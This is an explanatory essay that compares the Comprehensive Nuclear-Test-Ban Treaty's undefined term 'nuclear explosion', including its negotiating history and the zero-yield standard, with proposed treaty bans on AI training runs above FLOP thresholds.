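# The Test Ban Treaty's Undefined "Nuclear Explosion" and Proposed Bans on AI Training Runs

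## What does it mean to ban an activity instead of an object?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), open for signature since September 1996, forbids nuclear explosions everywhere and for any purpose, but it does not define "nuclear explosion". Under Article I, in the text given by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a state that joins may not carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and it must prevent such explosions wherever it has jurisdiction or control. The article's second paragraph also requires the state to refrain from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" one.

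Some people who fear advanced AI have proposed a similar rule for computing. One draft treaty appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban any "training run exceeding 1e24 FLOP or any post-training run exceeding 1e23 FLOP". A training run is a computation that changes a model's parameters to improve its performance. Its size is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps (1e24 means 10^24). No state has adopted such a ban.

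Both rules forbid an activity, so a state can comply with Article I and still keep every warhead it owns, and a company can comply with the limit on training and still keep every model it has already trained.

### Objects and acts

Many arms-control agreements limit objects instead. The notes to the same AI draft cite two: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed the individual warships each navy had to scrap, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. An object lasts long enough for someone to count it. A state with one warhead too many remains in breach until it dismantles the extra warhead, so an inspector who misses it the first time may find it later. People can still disagree about whether a half-built warhead counts, but they can examine the warhead itself.

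Once an activity is over, only its traces can be found. The nuclear part of an explosion lasts around a millionth of a second. An underground test then leaves a seismic signal that crosses the globe in minutes, a cavity in the rock, and perhaps some radioactive gas that seeps to the surface. One of the gases that monitoring stations look for, xenon-133, loses half its activity about every five days. A large training run lasts weeks or months, which gives monitors more time to detect it while it is happening. Afterwards, the owner can use the chips for other work and delete the logs. The trained model remains, but it is a file of numbers with no reliable record of how much computing went into it.

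Acts also have no clear start or end. A nuclear test could begin when engineers lower the device into the shaft or when the first atom splits. A computation that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday with new data could count as one run or two. Anyone who wants to stay under a limit can split an act into parts. A training run split in two can still produce the whole model, whereas a warhead cut in half is no longer a warhead. An act can also be renamed, so that a weapon test becomes an excavation project or a training run becomes a product update.

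Treaties usually ban an act because it is the step that produces new capability. In the CTBT's preamble, the states parties describe an end to explosions as a way of constraining "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". Those who are ahead also give up less under such a ban, since they keep what they have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues along similar lines for halting large-scale training while people go on using today's models. The paper calls for the halt to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once such a system exists, governments would also have to control its use, which would take more invasive measures.

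A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California restricts both an activity and an object. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP and forbids anyone from gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The limit on chips is meant to help enforce the limit on training. Training requires chips, which are expensive and physical, so inspectors who know where the chips are also know where a forbidden run could take place.

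### Fission, criticality and yield

A nuclear explosion starts with fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, releasing energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape from the material, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The rest cause further fissions, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. Its course depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If the first generation has N fissions, the n-th generation after it has N × k^n.

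With k below 1, the material is subcritical and the chain dies out. N original fissions lead to a total of N / (1 − k), so at k = 0.9 each original fission leads to a total of ten, including itself. With k equal to 1, the material is critical and the reaction continues at a constant rate, as in a steadily running power reactor. With k above 1, the material is supercritical and each generation of fissions is larger than the last. A weapon reaches this state when chemical explosives compress the nuclear material or drive pieces of it together, so that fewer neutrons escape before they hit a nucleus.

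The yield of a test is the energy released by its nuclear reactions, stated as the mass of TNT that would release as much. One fission releases about 3 × 10^-11 joules and a kiloton of TNT about 4 × 10^12 joules, so a one-kiloton yield takes about 10^23 fissions. If each generation were twice the size of the last, a single fission would lead to that total in about 76 generations, each lasting roughly ten billionths of a second. A yield equal to one *kilogram* of TNT would take about 56. In both cases k is above 1, and the larger yield, though a million times the smaller, needs only twenty more doublings, which take about a fifth of a millionth of a second.

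### The test-ban treaties

The CTBT had two main forerunners. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, reproduced in the US National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allowed underground explosions if no radioactive debris spread beyond the testing state's borders. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), or Threshold Test Ban Treaty, then limited each US and Soviet underground weapon test to 150 kilotons.

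A state could evade a cap on the size of each test by splitting a large test into smaller ones. It could, for example, fire two 100-kiloton devices side by side and report two lawful tests. A later protocol to the 1974 treaty therefore counts two or more explosions at a test site as a single test, and adds their yields, if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. A state could also have relabelled a weapon test as a peaceful explosion, since the treaty exempted those and both countries had run programmes to dig and mine with nuclear charges. To prevent this, the protocol counts every underground nuclear explosion at a declared test site as a weapon test, whatever its purpose.

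The protocol defines "explosion" as "the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister". Taken literally, that definition has no lower limit. The lack of one hardly mattered, since the cap was 150 kilotons and the right to inspect on site applied only to tests planned above 35. Under a total ban, people fight over the lower limit. The CTBT's negotiators took the phrase "any other nuclear explosion" from the 1963 treaty, so calling an explosion peaceful doesn't exempt it, but after long bargaining they left "explosion" undefined.

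Thirty years on, the treaty is still not in force. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that is preparing for the day when it will be, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Tonga supplied the latest ratification, on 7 July 2026, as the CTBTO announced that day. But entry into force requires ratification by all of 44 states that the treaty lists by name, chosen because they took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of these are missing:

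- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed and not ratified.
- Russia ratified and then revoked its ratification in November 2023.

President Clinton sent the treaty to the US Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Until the treaty enters into force, countries rely on voluntary moratoria, the American one dating from 1992. These have held fairly well. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, against more than 2,000 tests in the five decades before, and North Korea is the only country to have openly tested in this century. The organisation's monitoring network, planned at 337 facilities, is more than 90 percent complete. It detects shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and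 samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The moratoria also look less secure than they did, because both the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

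### Training, inference and the counting of FLOP

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. Their behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training is the process that sets the parameters. It usually starts with pretraining, which is general training on a very large body of data. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text that people have written. An algorithm then works out how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. This process is repeated for trillions of tokens.

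Developers rarely stop at pretraining. They may do continued pretraining, which applies the same method to large amounts of further text, general or specialised. They may use fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Or they may use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All training that follows pretraining, including fine-tuning and RL, is commonly called post-training. Inference, by contrast, means running a trained model to get outputs without changing its parameters, as happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

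Each of these except inference changes the model's parameters, so each is training in the plain sense of the word. Their names reflect purpose, data and scale. The developer more or less decides whether to call a run continued pretraining or a big fine-tuning job, and no physical threshold separates the two the way k = 1 separates a subcritical assembly from a supercritical one. Even the line between training and inference is less clean in practice than on paper, because in RL the model must run inference to generate attempts before they can be scored.

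For the size of a pretraining run there is a standard estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. A model with 20 billion parameters that trains on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs

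6 × (20 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is 4 percent below a limit of 10^24. Another 340 billion tokens would take it over the limit, if whoever does the counting adds the second stretch of training to the first. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

The formula is rough. It omits the computation that relates tokens to one another across a long text, and for the many recent models that send each token through only some of their parameters, only those parameters should be counted. Inference skips the adjustment step, so the 6 becomes a 2. The 20-billion-parameter model in the example therefore uses 4 × 10^10 FLOP per token at inference, and after 24 trillion tokens, running it will have taken as many operations as pretraining it. Popular models process many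 tokens, so an inspector cannot tell from a raw count of operations in a data centre whether anyone there has trained a model.

### Disputes over meaning, over fact, and over what permitted work can achieve

When governments argue about whether someone has broken a ban on an act, or whether the ban is worth having, they can be arguing about different questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

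Parties to a ban can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether it counts as the banned activity. In a hydronuclear experiment, for example, explosives drive fissile material until it becomes slightly supercritical and releases very little nuclear energy. VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, treats such experiments as violations because it reads the CTBT as a ban on any yield at all. Russia and China may read the treaty as allowing them, according to a National Academies study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Better seismometers would not settle this disagreement. Similarly, a company might take a model somebody else has published, train it for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and openly report every detail. People may still disagree about whether this was a new training run below the limit or the last part of an old one above it.

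In a dispute over fact, the parties agree on what is banned but not on what happened. The United States alleged in early 2026 that China had set off a very low-yield nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. In his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, calls the available seismic data inconclusive. He also says that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the ban to cover any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction. If he is right, the dispute is mostly about what took place in 2020, and redrafting Article I would not help settle that. The AI equivalent is a data center running its chips at full power, where the owner declares inference and a rival government suspects training.

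Other disputes concern what permitted work can achieve. Everybody may agree on what the rule means and accept that nobody has broken it, yet some may still think that it fails or favours one side. By May 2024 the United States had carried out 34 subcritical experiments under its moratorium. These experiments use explosives but cannot produce a self-sustaining chain reaction, and American weapons scientists combine them with computer simulation to maintain the stockpile. In August 2024 the head of the agency responsible said there were "no technical reasons" to resume nuclear explosive tests. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, has argued that a return to testing would mostly help Russia and China catch up, because the United States has many more past tests to draw on and much better computational tools. If so, the same prohibition leaves some states able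 to do much more than others.

With AI the permitted work may matter more, because its results improve from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. They therefore propose restricting research into better training methods as well, though they concede that this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

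## Why does the treaty not define "nuclear explosion"?

The negotiators of the CTBT considered several definitions of "nuclear explosion" and adopted none of them. They met from January 1994 to August 1996 in the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent body in Geneva that had 38 member states at the start of the talks. The Conference decides by consensus, so any member could block a text. Its members included the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All five said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but each also wanted to keep doing something that other delegations would have called a nuclear explosion.

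Four of them wanted to leave the term open for that reason. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history by a researcher who had reported on the talks from Geneva, describes how the United States, Russia, Britain and France at first seemed to work together to keep a definition out of the treaty. This would leave some ambiguity and let them continue low-yield tests. The five powers privately discussed which tests the ban should not cover, under the heading "activities not prohibited". The other delegations held few meetings on the treaty's scope during this time because they assumed there was little to discuss until the five had agreed.

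### What each nuclear power wanted to keep

The United States had the lowest threshold. Officials in Washington had argued in 1993 over a treaty that would allow tests up to one kiloton. The Clinton administration chose a comprehensive ban instead, but it treated any yield up to 1.8 kilograms of TNT (four pounds) as zero. It took this figure from the American "one-point safe" standard, which requires that an accidental detonation of a warhead's chemical explosive at a single point have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above that amount. A limit at that level would have let the United States carry out hydronuclear experiments, which are explosive-driven tests that release very little nuclear energy.

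Britain, Russia and France wanted room for larger tests. The five never discussed their figures openly in the Conference, so all the numbers come from reports of private talks, and the reports do not quite agree. The table compares Johnson's figures with three accounts from the time. ACRONYM Reports' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) is the bulletin series she was then writing for a group of British organisations, so it is not independent of her book. *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) is a paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation. Arnett's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban* reviews the 1994 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

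| State | Yield it wanted to keep, per Johnson | Other accounts | Johnson's figure as a multiple of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | 1.8 kg (ACRONYM Reports; Cochran and Paine) | 1 |
| Britain | about 45 kg | 40–50 kg (ACRONYM Reports) | 25 |
| Russia | 10 tons | at least 10 tons (ACRONYM Reports); a few tons to tens of tons (Cochran and Paine) | about 5,600 |
| France | 100–300 tons | 100–200 tons (Cochran and Paine); up to 200 tonnes (Arnett) | about 56,000–167,000 |
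| China | perhaps 500 tons, if there had to be a limit | several hundred tons (ACRONYM Reports) | about 280,000 |

Goldblat's *The CTBT* (1997) describes the same spread without giving figures by country. Some delegations took a "small" release of nuclear energy to mean a few kilograms, while others took it to mean tens or even several hundred tons, which is more than the force of certain battlefield nuclear weapons. NRDC's *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994) mentions a French limit of 100 kilograms, but only as an example of what France might choose. The later accounts put the French demand at least a thousand times higher.

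The figures differed because the five weapons programmes could learn different things from a small test. The other powers believed that American instruments and computer models were good enough to extract useful design information from a yield of 1.8 kilograms, and that their own were not. A senior Russian weapons scientist argued that Russia needed ten tons as a margin in case it miscalculated an accidental yield. According to Cochran and Paine, a test begins to show fusion, which modern weapons use to raise their yield, at 100 to 200 tons. France had not yet refined its computer simulations and wanted such data. Any single number would have favoured some of the five over the others.

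China refused to negotiate over yield limits. It proposed banning any nuclear weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy" and exempting explosions for peaceful purposes. This wording would have ruled out even tests within the American limit of 1.8 kilograms. China feared that it lacked the technology for hydronuclear tests. ACRONYM Reports judged that China proposed the strict wording mainly to obstruct a limit of a few kilograms, which China thought would help only the United States.

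Almost no delegations supported an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. China cited Article V of the NPT, which promises states without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions, but in 25 years no such state had asked for one. Other delegations also doubted that anyone could verify that weapons designers learned nothing from an explosion for mining or construction.

Britain and France wanted their own exemption to test the safety of their warheads "in exceptional circumstances", and France suggested one such test every five or ten years. Nobody outside the testing state could have verified that a safety test was not really a test of a better design. Even the other nuclear powers opposed the exemption, and Britain and France dropped the idea on 6 April 1995.

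### The plan for a private understanding

In March 1995 Australia proposed the general wording that is now Article I. The United States supported it, and Britain backed it when it gave up its safety tests. Neither country had yet given up hydronuclear experiments. The British ambassador said that the article should not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable, and listeners took this as a reference to those experiments.

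The five nuclear-weapon states hoped to settle the meaning of the treaty's general wording outside its text. According to Cochran and Paine, the five planned to agree among themselves on what the treaty did not prohibit. At a suitable moment, the chairman of the Conference would read their agreement into the negotiating record as the authoritative interpretation. The treaty itself would contain no numerical limit, and a government accused over a one-kilogram test could cite the record in its defense.

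Cochran and Paine thought this would not work. An interpretation agreed on by the five states would not bind the others if any of them objected when the chairman read it out, and objections were likely. The non-aligned states had said they opposed safety tests, and many delegations suspected the five wanted to keep improving their weapons. The five also had not agreed on an interpretation, since their figures ranged from less than two kilograms to several hundred tons.

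A permitted small test would also have been hard to tell from a forbidden larger one. Hydronuclear experiments scatter toxic plutonium, so states were likely to carry them out underground at existing test sites. The drilling and instruments would look much the same whether the planned yield was one kilogram or one kiloton.

A state could break a low yield limit while trying to respect it, because its scientists might not know a test's yield in advance. The United States had acknowledged 88 safety tests, and some had exceeded the four-pound criterion by tens or hundreds of tons. The 1994 NRDC memorandum suggested that a low limit would need an equivalent of the "whoops clause" in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which allowed for unintended breaches. Without one, the limit would favour states with the best calculations, or with enough money to start far below it and raise the yield gradually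 over many tests.

The plan might still have worked in 1994. Some non-nuclear states were then prepared to tolerate hydronuclear experiments at very low yields if the five nuclear powers could agree on them. The five could not agree, and that willingness faded the next spring. On 11 May 1995 the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised "utmost restraint" on testing until a test ban took effect. China set off a nuclear explosion four days later. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests in the Pacific. Five days after that, the American defense secretary confirmed that the United States was considering yield limits from zero to "several hundred tons". At a meeting on scope on 27 June, according to Johnson, opposition to any threshold hardened, and many delegations concluded that the Conference would now produce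 either a zero-yield ban or no treaty.

### The turn of August 1995

The American debate was about a limit of 500 tons. Robert Bell, the White House official responsible for arms control, explained the reasoning in *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). The government expected that within about ten years its laboratories could maintain the arsenal without nuclear tests, but the Defense Department worried about the years before that. If scientists found a serious fault in an important type of warhead and had to rebuild it, they might want to test the new version at least as far as "boosting", which needed about 500 tons.

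Boosting happens in the primary, the fission stage that sets off a modern weapon. The primary contains a little deuterium and tritium gas. Once fission has heated the gas enough, its nuclei fuse and release a burst of neutrons, which cause many more fissions.

The Department of Energy had asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether small tests were worth having. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, finished the study on 3 August, and the government released its conclusions the next day. They had reviewed every type of weapon due to stay in the arsenal, with a record of more than 1,000 American tests to draw on. Their answer depended on the yield:

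- **Below 1.8 kilograms:** To keep the yield this low, scientists must alter the primary so drastically that the test is a poor guide to small changes in the real weapon. At best it can confirm one-point safety, and the American arsenal did not need that confirmation.
- **Up to 100 tons:** A test shows part of the fission process before boosting. Drell and colleagues called this "a partial and possibly misleading performance indicator".
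- **About 500 tons:** Boosting begins, and scientists can extrapolate from the result to the full yield of the primary with some confidence.
- **Above about 10 kilotons:** Tests of this size might be necessary to certify the repair of a really serious fault.

A 500-ton test was thus the smallest with much value for the American arsenal, but only if such tests continued indefinitely. The tests would check rebuilt weapons, and a few tests in the 1990s could not check weapons rebuilt years or decades later. Drell and colleagues concluded that allowing 500-ton tests would in effect turn the comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty. They added that these tests mattered less than inspecting, maintaining and rebuilding the weapons.

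The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*, which criticized the ban, pointed out that even the JASON scientists thought continued tests below a kiloton could add to long-term confidence in the arsenal. This accurately reports one of the study's conclusions, but its last conclusion was that the United States could accept a permanent ban if it kept the usual right to withdraw. Garwin (1995), one of the JASON scientists, wrote that September that such tests would contribute much less than closer surveillance of the weapons, and that hydronuclear tests would contribute even less.

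France meanwhile faced a reaction it had not expected. Shoppers in several countries boycotted French goods, television crews filmed people pouring French wine down drains, and someone set fire to a French mission in Australia. In July French commandos boarded a Greenpeace ship near the test site, and broadcasters showed the pictures around the world. American campaigners sent the White House and the Department of Energy more than 35,000 letters and messages, and 137 members of Congress signed letters asking President Clinton for a zero-yield ban.

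On 10 August the French ambassador told the Conference that France wanted a "truly comprehensive prohibition" and accepted the Australian wording. The next day Clinton (1995), in *Remarks Announcing Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. The French statement had left slightly unclear whether France was giving up tests of any nuclear yield or only those with yields of hundreds of tons, but on 16 August France confirmed that it meant zero. Britain, which had no test site of its own and relied on the one in Nevada, followed on 14 September.

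French diplomats later claimed credit for the breakthrough, but Johnson gives more of it to the protests and to the outside experts who had publicized the five powers' private dispute. The bargaining also limited Clinton's options. According to ACRONYM Reports' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), China would not accept a four-pound limit as zero, so he had to choose between a real zero and a much higher limit, and the JASON study had found little value in tests below a kiloton. Bell said the government thought its chances of negotiating a 500-ton limit were "very remote".

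The administration dealt with the Defense Department's remaining worry through the treaty's exit clause instead of a definition. A state may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and Clinton declared that the safety and reliability of the American arsenal was such an interest. If the government could no longer certify a critical type of warhead, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. France, Britain and later Russia took similar positions. This approach required no yield limit, because a state that withdrew could conduct a ten-kiloton test as well as a 500-ton one.

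Russia resented the American decision and took longer. On 23 October 1995 Clinton announced, with President Yeltsin beside him, that both supported a true zero, but the Russian ambassador did not formally accept the Australian wording until 14 May 1996. On 28 March 1996 China gave up the phrase "which releases nuclear energy", because it saw a common understanding that the treaty would ban weapon tests without any threshold, but it still refused to ban peaceful explosions. It gave way on those before the talks ended, in exchange for a clause that lets a future review conference consider them if any party asks. The conference can recommend an amendment only by consensus, so any participant can block it.

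### Why the negotiators left the term open

By the summer of 1996 all five powers had accepted a ban without a threshold, and they could have written this into Article I. According to the US State Department's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, under Article I, the United States had decided at the outset that a definition was "unnecessary, and probably would be problematic". At that time the United States was still trying to keep its 1.8-kilogram threshold. A definition would have had to either ban hydronuclear experiments or openly permit them, and the United States wanted neither. This reason no longer applied after August 1995, so the case against a definition had to rest on others.

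One reason was that a definition was hard to draft. A definition based on yield needs a number, and any number above zero would have set a threshold, which the non-nuclear states had just rejected. Zero does not work well either, because a power reactor releases nuclear energy whenever it runs, and even a lump of plutonium on a shelf releases a little as some of its atoms split spontaneously. In a subcritical experiment, those fissions set off a few more. Read literally, a ban on every release of nuclear energy would therefore have covered reactors and subcritical experiments. The State Department's analysis stresses that Article I bans only nuclear explosions, "not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy".

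Instead of setting a number, the treaty could have listed what remained legal. The analysis gives such a list for American purposes, which officials described as illustrative. It includes computer modelling, experiments with pulsed reactors, subcritical experiments, and the operation of power reactors and particle accelerators. In a treaty, states might have taken anything missing from the list as forbidden, and every delegation would have had a say on each item.

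Laser fusion would have been an awkward case for any definition. In these experiments, lasers heat a pellet about a millimetre across until its nuclei fuse and release a very fast burst of energy. The United States had declared at an NPT conference in 1975 that such a pellet was not a nuclear explosive device, since a suitable vessel could contain the energy without damage. It could rely on that statement only as long as nobody asked the whole Conference on Disarmament, which negotiated the test ban, to put the point in writing.

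In a typical example of such drafting, Germany and Sweden proposed that the treaty ban preparations for a nuclear explosion as well as the explosion itself, so that other states could act before a test took place. Opponents, including four of the nuclear powers and Australia, replied that preparations were hard to define and to distinguish from legitimate work. The United States also had a more direct reason to object, because it planned to keep its test site ready in case it ever left the treaty. Germany and Sweden withdrew the proposal in 1996.

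Secrecy may also have been a reason, although the State Department's analysis does not mention it. A government that argues for a yield limit of ten tons instead of one has to explain what its scientists would learn from the higher yield. A technical definition based on how far explosives compress the material or how fast the neutrons multiply would come close to describing the first moments of a weapon's operation. In 1995 the US government still classified the number, yields and purposes of some experiments one of its laboratories had carried out during a moratorium more than thirty years earlier.

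Secrecy was a better argument against a technical definition than against a simple yield limit, which would have revealed much less. The American threshold was already public. The NRDC memorandum quotes a Department of Energy order that defines a "nuclear detonation" as a release of nuclear energy, within about a microsecond, equal to at least four pounds of TNT. Drell and colleagues also thought that monitors at a test site could measure neutrons without learning anything secret about bomb designs.

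The strongest reason was probably that the text without a definition already had enough support. In March 1995, delegations had understood the Australian wording as broad enough to allow low-yield tests. By the autumn, most of them read the same words as a ban on all such tests. France, the United States and Britain had each announced their change of policy in a speech, without having to negotiate new wording. A new definition would have given Russia, which had not yet formally accepted a zero-yield ban, another chance to argue for allowing tests with yields measured in tons, and China another chance to argue for allowing peaceful explosions. The draft treaty at the end of 1995 ran to 97 pages, with more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed text, and the negotiators had less than a year left to finish it. According to ACRONYM Reports, some of them worried in late 1995 that trying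 to define a nuclear explosion could do more harm than good.

### The case for a written definition

Cochran and Paine had offered a draft that avoided some of these difficulties. It kept the Australian wording and added a ban on "any release of nuclear energy [exceeding X grams]" that results from the deliberate assembly or compression of fissile or fusion material "by means of chemical high explosive or propellants". Reactors and laser fusion fall outside this definition without any list of exemptions, because they do not use chemical explosives to compress their fuel. The brackets left room for a very small allowance. Without one, the text could have banned subcritical experiments, which also release a trace of nuclear energy.

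They argued that a written rule was safer than an unwritten one because each state could interpret the technical term "hydronuclear" loosely. The United States might limit its tests to yields of four pounds while another government called a ten-ton explosion a safety test, and both could claim to respect the treaty. They also thought that hydronuclear tests added too little to the safety of existing weapons to justify making verification harder.

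India took up the idea in June 1995 with different wording. Its draft covered compression "by chemical explosive or other means", and "other means" could include lasers, although India itself wanted to develop laser fusion. The draft also required each state to prevent explosions in places beyond its jurisdiction or control, which no state can do. Some delegates thought the draft left a loophole for peaceful explosions, and the nuclear powers objected that it would outlaw the use of nuclear weapons in war. India later added "rapid" before "assembly or compression" to show that it did not mean civilian work, but this persuaded few.

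Most of these faults were in India's wording, not in the idea of a definition. India invited the sceptics to help fix the text, but neither the Western delegations nor the Western campaigners who had wanted hydronuclear tests banned replied. Both preferred to seek a shared understanding that the Australian wording meant zero yield. They were probably right that this was the quicker way to a treaty, since a new draft would have needed approval from nuclear powers that had already rejected India's.

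China had made the most general argument for precision at the start of the talks, when it asked for clear-cut texts without ambiguities that might lead to "different interpretations, misunderstandings or disputes in the future". China had its own motives, as its campaign for peaceful explosions showed, and it too eventually accepted the undefined term. But the risk it described was real, as the statements in which the nuclear powers announced their agreement show.

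Britain said that the treaty should permit no test explosion "involving any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". Taken literally, this could cover experiments that the United States regarded as legal. The U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997) records the American government's statement that the treaty bans every nuclear explosion "however small", which leaves open what counts as an explosion. The Russian ambassador accepted a ban "without any 'thresholds'" and surprised his colleagues by adding that Russia had always opposed thresholds, though it had spent much of the talks trying to keep ten-ton tests permitted. A government can consistently hold both positions if it thinks that a small enough test is not an explosion.

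## Where does the zero-yield line run?

The United States reads the treaty as setting a zero-yield standard, under which a test is a nuclear explosion if it produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. A test that stays short of that is legal, even if a great many atoms split and release energy. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, applied this criterion to an underground experiment in Nevada in May 2024. NNSA called the experiment "consistent with the zero-yield standard" because it "did not form a self-sustaining, supercritical nuclear chain reaction" (Kimball, 2024, *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*).

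The criterion is whether k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rises above 1 at any moment. Explosives raise k by squeezing a piece of plutonium, and k falls again as the plutonium flies apart.

### The arithmetic on either side of k = 1

Each fission releases about 3.2 × 10^-11 joules, so a yield equivalent to one kilogram of TNT requires about 1.3 × 10^17 fissions. A yield at the four-pound (1.8-kilogram) limit that the United States once wanted requires about 2.4 × 10^17.

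Suppose a single fission starts the reaction and each generation is twice the size of the last. Counting the first fission as generation one, the total after n generations is 2^n − 1 fissions. After 57 generations, 1.4 × 10^17 fissions have released energy equivalent to 1.1 kilograms of TNT. The 58th generation raises the total to 2.9 × 10^17 fissions and the yield to 2.2 kilograms, taking it over the limit. The sequence takes about 0.6 microseconds.

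The yield of a chain reaction rises smoothly through four pounds of TNT, as it does through four ounces, and no physical change marks either point. Anyone who wants to stop just short of a yield limit has to predict the reaction to within about one generation of fissions.

When k is below 1, later generations soon add almost no fissions to the total. At k = 0.9, one initial fission leads to only ten in all, and the total has already reached 9.95 after 50 generations. Such a reaction could still release as much energy as four pounds of TNT, but only if an outside source started about 2.4 × 10^16 fissions.

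Close to the line, the two kinds of reaction look much alike. Suppose two experiments each begin with a burst of 10^10 fissions and run for a microsecond, or 100 generations. In one, k is 0.99, and each initial fission leads to about 64 in all. In the other, k is 1.01, and each leads to about 173. The first releases about 20 joules of nuclear energy and the second about 55, both far less than the thousand or so from a burning match. Yet the zero-yield standard allows the first and forbids the second. Someone measuring k inside the experiment could tell which side of the line it was on, but an observer listening from the next valley would hear only the chemical explosive.

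### Hydronuclear experiments

Hydronuclear experiments fall just on the forbidden side of the line. They are called "hydro" because the metal core flows like a fluid under the pressure of the explosive. The core becomes slightly supercritical, but too briefly for the reaction to grow large. If each generation had 1% more fissions than the last, a reaction that began with one fission would need about 3,600 generations, or some 36 microseconds, to release the energy of four pounds of TNT.

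Weapons scientists wanted hydronuclear experiments mainly to check that warheads were one-point safe. Cochran and Paine explain that calculations were unreliable because an explosion that starts at one point is lopsided and has to be modelled in three dimensions. In the experiments, scientists alter the device so that the reaction cannot go far, set off the explosive and measure the neutrons and gamma rays released. They then compare the reaction's growth with their computer codes' predictions. If the predictions were accurate for the altered device, the scientists can trust the codes somewhat more for the real one.

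The best-known series took place at Los Alamos between 1958 and 1961, while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were observing a moratorium on nuclear tests. Published accounts put it at about 35 experiments, the largest with a yield of less than half a pound (about 0.2 kilograms) of TNT. Cochran and Paine estimated that a weapon state could assess the safety of a design against a one-point accident with a yield of 0.05 kilograms or less, though a state with weaker computer models might have to approach the answer gradually over several tests. According to its records, Los Alamos also apparently used at least one experiment to help develop a small battlefield warhead, even though it could already draw on 194 full nuclear explosions. Russian sources cited by Cochran and Paine say the Soviet Union carried out many similar experiments with yields under 100 kilograms.

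The US government evidently did not think the Los Alamos experiments broke its moratorium. Under the zero-yield standard, any of them that went supercritical would now break the treaty. The physics is the same, but people have chosen to draw the line in a different place.

The older view had some merit. In a hydronuclear experiment, the chemical explosive blows the core apart. The nuclear energy may melt the core, but it does not heat it enough to make it explode as a bomb does. In everyday language, this is a chemical explosion with some fission in it. Cochran and Paine mention a narrow definition of "hydronuclear" along these lines, under which the nuclear energy must be too small to disturb the motion caused by the chemical explosive. A treaty could have drawn its line at the point where the nuclear energy begins to affect that motion.

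That point, though, depends on the device, and a government would have to calculate it and persuade others that the calculation was right. It also lies on the steep part of the curve, where a few generations make a large difference. The condition k = 1 is the same for every device and lies before the steep part begins.

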